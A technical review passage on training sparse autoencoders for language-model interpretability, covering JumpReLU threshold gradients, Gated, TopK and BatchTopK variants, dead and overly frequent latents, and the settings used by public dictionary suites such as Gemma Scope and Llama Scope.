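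Both columns use $\lambda = 1$, but the coefficient means something different in each loss, so a value tuned for one can't be used to choose the value for the other. In the L1 loss, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of latent value, and in the L0 loss it is the penalty per firing latent. If all the activations doubled in length, keeping the same balance between reconstruction error and penalty would require doubling $\lambda$ in the L1 loss and quadrupling it in the L0 loss.

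The constants in both rules also depend on whether the loss halves the squared error. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the rules from one step of a standard iterative solver for sparse codes. An L1 penalty makes the step subtract a constant from each pre-activation and set negative results to zero, and an L0 penalty makes it a JumpReLU. Because the paper halves the squared error, it subtracts $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$ and sets the JumpReLU threshold at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

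### A gradient for the threshold

Penalizing L0 brings back the problem of zero gradients. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 and its threshold is 1. Moving the threshold to 1.01 changes neither the output nor the number of latents that fire, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero. The same is true if the pre-activation is 0.5. The loss changes only when the threshold passes the pre-activation, and then it jumps. With ordinary gradients, every threshold would stay at its initial value throughout training.

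The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.01 turns the latent off on every token whose pre-activation lies between those two numbers. On each of these tokens the squared error changes by some amount $I$, and the penalty falls by $\lambda$. If 0.1% of tokens lie in the gap, the average loss changes by 0.001 times the average of $I - \lambda$. Dividing by the 0.01 that the threshold moved, and letting that distance shrink, gives the derivative for latent $i$:

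$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

The first term in the bracket is the average of $I_i$ over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. It measures how much a borderline firing helps the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for that firing. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small change in the threshold affects.

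The threshold stops moving when turning off firings at the threshold would raise the squared error by an average of $\lambda$, the L0 penalty per firing. For the noise-free latent, turning off a firing of strength $\theta$ raises the squared error from 0 to $\theta^2$, so the threshold settles where $\theta^2 = \lambda$, as before. Turning off a false firing of strength $\theta$ lowers the squared error by $\theta^2$, if the other latents already reconstruct the activation correctly. If a quarter of the readings at the threshold are false, the average of $I$ is $\theta^2/2$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the threshold settles at about 1.41 instead of 1. The same loss therefore sets a higher threshold for a latent with a noisier encoder direction.

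Rajamanoharan and colleagues write $I$ in a form that a training program can compute:

$$I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and a latent exactly at its threshold contributes half its value to $\hat{x}$. With that convention, multiplying out the squares shows that $I_i$ equals the squared error with the latent off minus the squared error with it on.

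### The straight-through estimator

In a finite batch, almost no token will have a pre-activation exactly at the threshold. Statisticians handle this with kernel density estimation, which estimates a density at a point from the samples close to it. For a batch of $N$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the estimate of the derivative is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_n) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{z_i(x_n) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

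In the simplest version, $K$ is 1 when its argument is between −½ and ½ and 0 otherwise, so only tokens in a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold count. This width is called the bandwidth.

Training software computes gradients by multiplying derivatives backward from the loss to each parameter. A straight-through estimator replaces a zero or undefined derivative with a substitute in this backward calculation, without changing the forward calculation. Two derivatives with respect to the threshold need substitutes. The substitute is $-\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K$ for the JumpReLU's output and $-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K$ for the step function that equals 1 when the latent fires and 0 otherwise.

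The derivative of the squared error with respect to a latent's value is $-2d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$, which equals $-I_i/\theta_i$. Multiplying it by the first substitute gives $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}I_i K$. The penalty adds $\lambda$ times the second substitute, or $-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\lambda K$. The sum of these two terms, averaged over the batch, is the kernel density estimate above.

This derivation is the strongest part of the paper because it shows that the straight-through estimator estimates the true gradient of the average loss, so its errors are the familiar errors of density estimation. People often choose straight-through estimators because they work, with little argument about what they compute.

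One of those errors arises because the program computes $I$ with the latent fully on or fully off, not half on. The result is too low by $\theta^2$ for a token just above the threshold and too high by the same amount for a token just below it. These errors cancel on average if the density is nearly constant across the window, because the window extends equally far on both sides of the threshold.

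### One batch by hand

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, the bandwidth is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1. Ten tokens have pre-activations within 0.05 of the latent's threshold, and the average of $I$ over those ten is 0.6. The other 990 contribute nothing. The estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times (0.6 - 1)}{1000 \times 0.1} = -0.04$$

Since 1% of the tokens fall in a window of width 0.1, the density estimate is 0.1. Each borderline firing reduces the squared error by an average of $I = 0.6$ but adds 1 to the penalty, so the gradient is $0.1 \times (0.6 - 1) = -0.04$. The optimiser therefore raises the threshold, which stops some of these firings. If the average of $I$ had been 1.5, the gradient would have been +0.05 and the threshold would have fallen.

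A single batch is weak evidence. If $I$ varied across the ten tokens with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average would be about 0.3, nearly as large as the 0.4 gap that determines the direction of the move. A wider window would reduce this noise by including more tokens, but some of those firings would not be borderline, which biases the estimate.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites after they rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. This makes the window very narrow. For example, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens fires about 41 times in a batch of 4,096. If its values are spread evenly over a range of 0.1 above its threshold, one falls inside the window less than once every two batches. Training still works, presumably because each step moves the threshold only slightly and a run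 has about two million steps. Replacing the rectangular window with a triangular or bell-shaped one made little difference.

Their recipe trains the logarithm of the threshold, so the threshold always stays positive. Thresholds start at 0.001, and $\lambda$ rises from zero over the first 10,000 steps. The program applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first, because a threshold smaller than half the bandwidth would otherwise let negative pre-activations into the window. Adam worked slightly better with less averaging of past gradients than usual, and the final recipe uses none.

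These settings don't carry over to every problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations, uses a bandwidth and initial thresholds of 1.0, a thousand times larger, and reports good results. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) had less success using JumpReLU in an adapter, a small added network that steers a language model by adjusting sparse features. The thresholds began to learn only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the adapter's other weights could tolerate. Even then, the JumpReLU version did not beat an L1 penalty within a limited tuning budget. An adapter is not a sparse autoencoder, but this failure is a reason to check that thresholds move during training.

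### What the other weights learn from

The straight-through estimator applies only to the thresholds, one number per latent. The L0 penalty sends no gradient to the encoder, the decoder or the offsets, so these train on reconstruction error alone. The previous section reported evidence that an L1 penalty damages the learned directions as well as the latent values. The L0 penalty affects those directions only indirectly, by changing the thresholds.

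The L0 penalty also removes the need to fix the length of each decoder direction, as earlier designs did, because rescaling a latent doesn't change how often it fires. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still kept the lengths at 1 in their experiments, but later found that removing this constraint did not change the balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

A fixed price per latent has a practical drawback, since nobody knows in advance what L0 a given $\lambda$ will produce. The same estimator can train a loss with a target:

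$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

On the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 9B, this loss produced autoencoders with an L0 close to the target and about the same reconstruction quality as the original loss. Because the loss squares each token's deviation from the target, it also penalizes variation between tokens in the number of firing latents.

Training can miss the target L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with this penalty and a target of 256, but added noise before the threshold. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, so the result shows how the penalty behaves under stress more than how it behaves in normal use.

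### Gated autoencoders

JumpReLU was not the first design to separate whether a latent fires from how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had done so a few months earlier with the Gated autoencoder, whose encoder has two paths. The gate path decides which latents are on:

$$f_{\text{gate}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

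The magnitude path is an ordinary ReLU encoder with its own weights and offset, and the latent's value is the product of the two paths' outputs. The paths share their directions to avoid doubling the size of the encoder, so each latent adds only one scale factor and one extra offset.

When its gate and magnitude paths share encoder directions, a Gated autoencoder computes a JumpReLU. For example, if the scale factor is 1, the gate's offset is −1 and the magnitude path has no offset, a latent fires when its dot product exceeds 1 and outputs the dot product unchanged. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 does the same.

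The gate in a Gated SAE is a step function, so it has the same missing gradient as the JumpReLU threshold. Instead of estimating that gradient, as JumpReLU training does, the Gated loss puts an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. It also adds a second reconstruction term, which penalizes the error when those same values are used to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This term increases the compute for each training step by half.

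To allow for that extra computation, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated versions still needed only half as many firing latents for the same effect on the language model's predictions. The researchers concede that deleting the L1 autoencoders' many weak firings after training might have closed part of the gap. Raters scored 342 latents without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the Gated latents 0.13 more interpretable on a scale from 0 to 2, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26.

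They discuss an objection that also applies to JumpReLU. The model under study contains no step functions, so an encoder with a jump could fit patterns that the model doesn't use. They saw no sign of this on held-out text, but did not test whether the latents correspond to intermediate steps in the model's computation. The jump also causes problems for attribution methods that add up gradients along a path between two inputs.

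### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. For each token, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the squared error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied this older idea to language models and used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Because L0 equals $k$, researchers can compare two dictionaries at the same sparsity without searching for the right $\lambda$.

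"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested for shrinkage by fixing the decoder and the set of latents that fired on each token, then solving for the values that would best reconstruct the activation. In L1 autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, as shrinkage predicts. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two methods, which again suggests that L1 training causes harm beyond shrinkage.

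In another experiment, they trained ReLU autoencoders with a weak L1 penalty, then replaced the ReLU with TopK or a single fixed threshold. At the same L0, this sometimes worked better than training with a stronger L1 penalty, which fits the previous section's finding that a weak L1 penalty can produce good directions but too many firings. Someone with an old L1 dictionary can therefore try adding a threshold before training a new one.

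TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents regardless of how much there is to describe, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. The dictionary also becomes fitted to the value of $k$ used in training. Allowing slightly more latents afterwards improves the reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it substantially worse.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule. They keep the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations from a batch of $n$ tokens, so each token uses $k$ latents on average but can use more or fewer. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that begins each text, which carries little information, was among the tokens that used very few.

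Choosing which activations to keep across a batch makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch, which is unacceptable when someone later wants to interpret one sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation kept in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold. The finished encoder is a JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all latents.

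| Method | A latent fires when its pre-activation is | What controls sparsity | Latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | above zero | price per unit of value | varies |
| Gated | above the latent's own cut-off | L1 price on the gate | varies |
| JumpReLU | above the latent's own threshold | price per firing latent | varies |
| TopK | among the $k$ largest for that token | $k$ | exactly $k$ |
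| BatchTopK | among the $n \times k$ largest in the batch | $k$ | $k$ on average |

All five set negative pre-activations to zero, at least in normal use. Zhu and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a model may represent opposites such as male and female as the two ends of one direction, and a non-negative code needs two latents to represent them. Their alternative keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. They report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, but a latent that has a different meaning for each sign is harder to interpret.

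### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31, with a range of sparsity levels for each method. They did not include autoencoders trained with the plain L1 penalty, so all three methods compared already address shrinkage.

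Their main measure of quality was the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A smaller increase means that the dictionary has kept more of what the model uses to predict text. They plotted the increase against L0, computed over 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated, and as well as TopK or slightly better. (Whether curves of this kind are a sound test is a question for the section on choosing L0.)

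Better reconstruction would be less useful if the latents were harder to understand, so the researchers also ran two tests of interpretability. The first used 81 autoencoders, three for every combination of method, layer and site, with L0 close to 20, 75 and 150. Five people each rated one latent from every autoencoder, which gave 405 ratings. The raters saw text examples from across each latent's range of values and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic.

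The three methods received similar ratings, but the test could detect only fairly large differences. Each method had 135 ratings, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. Each autoencoder had only five ratings, so the study provides almost no information about any particular dictionary.

The automated test was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Google's Gemini Flash model read passages on which a latent fired, along with the latent's values, and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict the latent's value on every token without seeing the true values. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. The average score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, and slightly higher still for TopK, but scores varied far more between latents of the same method. A JumpReLU autoencoder with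 random weights scored markedly lower, though clearly above zero.

Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the description, so a description that fits those passages can score well even if it misses the latent's behaviour elsewhere. The averages also mix dictionaries with very different L0. The two tests support little more than the claim that JumpReLU does not make latents noticeably harder to interpret.

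Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods. Part of their case is that it takes less computation, because it needs neither the Gated method's second reconstruction nor TopK's sorting of pre-activations. They also list several limitations. The published results come from one model, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results. Nobody knows how well either interpretability test predicts whether a dictionary will be useful. The method introduces two new settings, the initial threshold and the bandwidth. Like TopK, it produces more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than the Gated method does.

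### Does the advantage hold up?

In June 2024, Anthropic found that Gated and TopK autoencoders had clearly lower squared reconstruction error than its standard L1 autoencoders at the same L0, even though it had spent more effort tuning the standard ones. The two new methods performed about equally well. Blind scoring of 100 latents showed no discernible difference in quality between any of the methods.

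JumpReLU's small lead over TopK is less certain. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error in all three settings, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions in two of them. They trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth as many as in *Jumping Ahead*. The shorter training may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage, because its thresholds learn from so few tokens in each batch.

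*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader comparison on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents trained on 500 million tokens. When fewer than 100 latents fired per token, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and finally the L1-trained ReLU. Between 100 and 500 latents per token, the differences mostly disappeared, but the ReLU still did worse than the others. The ranking on reconstruction did not reliably predict the ranking on the other tests.

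Gao and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and Bussmann and colleagues each found that their own new method performed best, or nearly best, overall. This is common when researchers know how to tune their own method better than the others. The differences among the newer methods are small enough that their order can depend on tuning, model and training length. A reader choosing a method can reasonably give more weight to convenience, such as being able to set L0 directly, than to the published rankings.

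JumpReLU remains in wide use. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) chose it for a public collection of autoencoders covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts it for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, citing the results on Gemma rather than making a new comparison. McDougall and colleagues describe the improvement in reconstruction as slight, but they also chose JumpReLU because the straight-through estimator works for any penalty based on which latents fire. They could therefore train towards a target L0 and add a separate penalty for latents that fire too often.

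## Fixing dead latents, stuck thresholds and latents that fire too often

Reconstruction error and L0 are averages, so a dictionary can score well on both even if most of its latents never fire or a few dozen fire almost constantly. Anyone training a dictionary therefore also needs to check how often each latent fires.

### Why latents die

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. When a ReLU outputs zero, its slope is also zero, so neither the reconstruction error nor the L1 penalty gives a gradient to that latent's encoder weights. If a few bad training steps push its pre-activation below zero on every token in the data, the basic loss cannot revive it. This can leave much of a dictionary unused. In some of the MLP dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

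Bricken and colleagues saw more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, the data was repeated or the training ran for too long. They also found a large group of latents that were effectively dead but still fired occasionally, so a count of latents that never fire misses them. When they plotted firing rates on a logarithmic scale, many dictionaries showed two peaks. Almost all the latents in the peak near one token in 100,000 were interpretable, but almost none of the effectively dead ones, which peaked near one in 10 million, were.

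In a replication, Neel Nanda noticed that these very rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic offered an explanation in February 2024. The latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active throughout the dataset. Because the encoder first subtracts the decoder's offset, those neurons give it a nearly constant input, and weights of the opposite sign act as a negative offset. Training had pushed these latents down in every available way whenever they fired. On this account, the L1 penalty produces the rare hump by killing latents before they find a useful direction.

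Papers define "dead" differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents that fire on fewer than one token in 10 million. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) called a latent inactive if it did not fire in 100,000 tokens, and considered it satisfactory for about 10% of latents to be inactive. By that definition, a good latent for a feature that appears once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of being counted as inactive.

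### Restarting them

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents during training, which they called resampling:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. Give each of these activations a chance of selection proportional to its squared loss, so that one with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be picked.
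4. For each dead latent, draw one activation, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, with a fifth of the average length among living latents, and set its encoder offset to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight that has changed.

The third step assigns restarted latents to the activations that the dictionary reconstructs worst. Their short encoder weights make them fire weakly, and only on similar activations, so they disturb the rest of the dictionary as little as possible.

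This worked better than doing nothing and better than giving dead latents random weights. But the loss still jumped at each restart, and restarting too often made training diverge. A single activation also mixes several features, so a restarted latent begins with a mixed direction that training still has to narrow to one feature.

Resampling is also unreliable on larger models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it for Gated autoencoders with the original L1 loss at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and about 40% of the latents still died. Their JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had few dead latents without resampling.

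### Giving silent latents a gradient

The TopK autoencoders in that comparison were trained with an auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues introduced. It uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (up to 512 of them in the Gemma runs) to reconstruct the error left over after the $k$ chosen latents have reconstructed an activation, and adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight. At every step, this gives those dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the chosen latents miss, without sudden restarts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it also slightly improved reconstruction at a given L0.

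Ghost grads, a related method from Anthropic, gave a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in Anthropic's first experiments on larger ones.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a simpler term for JumpReLU autoencoders, the pre-activation loss:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Whenever a latent's pre-activation $z_i$ is below its threshold $\theta_i$, the term pushes it up, with the same force however far below it is. (Anthropic's published formula has the latent's output $f_i$ in place of $z_i$. A silent latent's output is always zero, so only the pre-activation gives the gradient that the accompanying text describes.)

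The weight $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003 because the push applies on nearly every token. For a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens, the pushes between two firings add up to a weight of about 0.3. For a dead latent, no other gradient counteracts them. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even this small push should move a dead latent at close to the full learning rate. Anthropic found the term "extremely helpful" against dead latents.

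Anthropic also tries to stop latents from dying early. Before training, it uses a sample of the data to set each latent's encoder offset so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of tokens, where $m$ is the number of latents. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents, each one starts by firing on 10% of tokens, and about 10,000 fire on any given token. The sparsity penalty then reduces this number, but every latent has had a chance to learn something first. The rule can't work as stated for a dictionary with fewer than 10,000 latents, because the fraction would exceed 1.

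Llama Scope does something similar for TopK. With a fixed $k$, some latents did not fire until halfway through training, so training instead starts with $k$ equal to the number of dimensions, 4,096, and reduces it to 50 over the first tenth of the run. This made dead latents rare enough that Llama Scope dropped the auxiliary loss.

### Thresholds that do not move

JumpReLU training can also fail because the thresholds stay too low. With the original recipe, L0 may barely drop for the first billion tokens or so, and raising $\lambda$ during that time appears to do nothing, so the run looks broken. One practitioner reported this in 2025 from experience, not a controlled test, but the recipe's settings make it plausible.

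The thresholds start at 0.001, and training adjusts their logarithms with a learning rate of 0.00007. When successive gradients are consistent, Adam changes a parameter by about the learning rate at each step. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 changes its logarithm by 4.6, which at that rate takes about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens in batches of 4,096. But the gradients are often inconsistent, and many batches have no token inside the narrow window around a given threshold, so the change could easily take several times longer.

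Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a worse version of the problem, in which too small a bandwidth makes the gradient estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the dictionary never becomes sparse. If the bandwidth is too large, the dictionary is sparse but reconstructs less well. They kept the original bandwidth of 0.001. They trained every dictionary on at least 4 billion tokens, so a slow start mattered little. A training run of 500 million tokens could end before the thresholds reach suitable values.

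Anthropic's January 2025 recipe changes almost every relevant setting:

| | Original JumpReLU recipe | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | $\lambda$ per firing latent | $\lambda \tanh(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2)$, summed over latents |
| Parameters the penalty trains | thresholds | all |
| Scale of activations | mean squared length 1 | average length $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
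| Starting threshold | 0.001 | about 1.1 |
| Rise of $\lambda$ from zero | first 10,000 steps | the whole run |
| Decoder directions | length 1 | any length |
| Extra term for dead latents | none | pre-activation loss |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0002, falling to zero over the last 20% |
| Averaging of past gradients in Adam ($\beta_1$) | 0 | 0.9 |

The decoder's weights start as random numbers between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by $n/m$. The decoder's offset starts at zero. Training uses Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and no weight decay, and clips the length of the gradient to 1. Anthropic suggests a final $\lambda$ of about 10 in one place and 20 in another. Because $\lambda$ rises throughout training, the L0 at the halfway point reflects only half of the final penalty and is a poor guide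 to the final L0.

Relative to the scale of the activations, Anthropic's window is about 30 times wider if the decoder directions have a length near 1. Its bandwidth is 2,000 times larger, but its activations are also 64 times longer when they have 4,096 dimensions. The wider window lets many more tokens contribute to each threshold's gradient. The thresholds also start much closer to useful values.

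The other change that plausibly matters is that Anthropic's penalty adjusts the encoder as well as the threshold, so it can reduce a weak activation even before the threshold changes.

Anthropic says that it did not extensively test its choices one at a time, so we can't tell from its description which of them frees the thresholds. The averaging in Adam and letting the decoder's length vary probably don't matter, since they made little or no difference to the original recipe. Widening the window alone may have drawbacks, given what Lieberum and colleagues saw at large bandwidths. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used the whole recipe on small synthetic problems and reports that L0 settled near the correct value for a wide range of $\lambda$.

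### The trouble with tanh

The tanh penalty behaves like L1 for weak firings and like L0 for strong ones. A latent that adds a vector of length 0.05 to the reconstruction incurs about 0.2 of the maximum penalty $\lambda$. This fraction rises to 0.76 at length 0.25, 0.96 at 0.5, and practically 1 from length 1 upwards. Shrinking a strongly firing latent therefore reduces its penalty by almost nothing.

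Anthropic had tried this penalty a year earlier on autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU, hoping to fix shrinkage. At a given L0, the autoencoders trained with it preserved more of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a large number of latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens.

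Anthropic could not get rid of the latents that fired too often under the tanh penalty. One theory was that L1 keeps latents rare by continuing to push down on strong activations, which tanh stops doing. The total amount of push does not seem to be all that matters, since even a strong tanh penalty did not eliminate the frequent latents. Anthropic set the method aside as no longer promising, then brought it back in 2025 with JumpReLU. In its 2025 description, Anthropic doesn't report whether the frequent latents returned, so anyone who adopts the recipe would need to check for them.

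### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

JumpReLU with a plain L0 penalty has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Gemma 2 9B study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on over 10% of tokens, even in the least sparse dictionaries. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is 79 latents. If each fired on 10% of tokens, together they would supply about eight of the firings on an average token, which is a noticeable part of every explanation when L0 is below 100.

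These latents tended to be less interpretable than the others, though less so in sparser dictionaries. TopK autoencoders had as many of them or more. Gated autoencoders had fewer than JumpReLU when the cut-off was 10% of tokens, but at 1% they had about as many, and considerably more when L0 was high.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, explain why an L0 penalty allows them. Averaged over a batch, the penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \omega_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs exactly as much as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. If the frequent latent helps reconstruction more, training will keep it. Their replacement charges extra for frequency:

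$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the penalty increases by 1% for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens and becomes six times as large for one that fires on half of them.

In tests on dictionaries of 131,000 latents at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution looking much the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with plain JumpReLU at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated.

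The effect on interpretability depends on how the scores are averaged. The automated scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by how often it fires. With this weighting, the new penalty tended to beat plain JumpReLU, although Gated autoencoders did best at low L0. The weighting is reasonable because otherwise a dictionary could reconstruct activations almost entirely with a few uninterpretable latents and still score well by filling the rest with latents for particular pairs of words.

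Even so, Smith and colleagues are unsure that the penalty is an improvement. It may only break up a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to read. Splitting a latent this way does lower the penalty. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, one latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of $2\lambda$. If eight latents divide those tokens so that each fires on 5% of all tokens, their total penalty is $0.6\lambda$, and L0 is the same.

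They also worry that the frequent latents may be real features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. A non-negative code would produce such pairs if the model stored a quantity that can be positive or negative and is rarely zero. Retraining from a different random start gives different frequent latents, but they span the same subspace. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the same 10% cut-off and also argues against treating these latents as a defect.

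The stable subspace is good evidence that the model represents something there. The unstable latents suggest that the dictionary has not found the right directions within that subspace, or that no particular directions are right. In either case, a frequency penalty would reduce the number of latents that fire too often without making that part of the model easier to understand. The penalty is still a sensible choice for someone who wants short lists of readable latents and accepts leaving that part out.

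### What the public suites use

Most people download a dictionary instead of training one, so the habits of a few released suites matter a good deal.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Llama Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, parts of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B |
| Training | JumpReLU, L0 penalty | TopK with $k = 50$ | JumpReLU, target L0, frequency penalty |
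| Latents | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 and 128,000 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | none | 0.001 |
| Start of training | $\lambda$ rises over 10,000 steps | $k$ falls over first 10% | $\lambda$ rises over 50,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0008 | 0.00007 |

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues followed the original JumpReLU recipe closely. They trained the smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the largest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion, leaving out the markers that begin and end each text. Storing 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes. Storing activations still took far fewer resources than rerunning the model for every new dictionary, and let them vary the sparsity freely.

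After training, He and colleagues replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 latents fire on an average token, which makes the released dictionaries JumpReLU autoencoders. They also aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to fire on over 10% of tokens. Setting $k = 50$ already guarantees this, because 2% of 32,768 latents firing that often would mean more than 65 active latents per token.

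McDougall and colleagues kept the original bandwidth, learning rate and starting thresholds for Gemma Scope 2. Their extra penalty on frequent latents eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time in the residual-stream dictionaries they measured. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest and is meant to reduce absorption. For chat models, they continued training the base models' dictionaries on conversations in which the Gemma models had written the responses.

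Later suites use different methods. The Qwen3 dictionaries of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* use JumpReLU with the plain L0 penalty. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a community release for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, uses TopK with $k = 50$ and the auxiliary loss, computed over 512 latents and weighted by 1/32. Each of its dictionaries was trained on only 110 million tokens. With so few tokens, the original JumpReLU recipe would probably have left most thresholds far too low.

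## Choosing how many latents should fire

With any method, the researcher has to choose L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. Most papers train dictionaries at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against it. On these plots, every point on the curve looks like a reasonable choice, and a lower L0 seems to give a shorter list of active latents but more error.

Cunningham and colleagues consistently found a smooth curve when they plotted error against L0. If every activation were a sum of about 20 features, the error might instead fall quickly until L0 reached 20 and then level off. They took the smooth curve as some evidence against a single correct way to decompose activations, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

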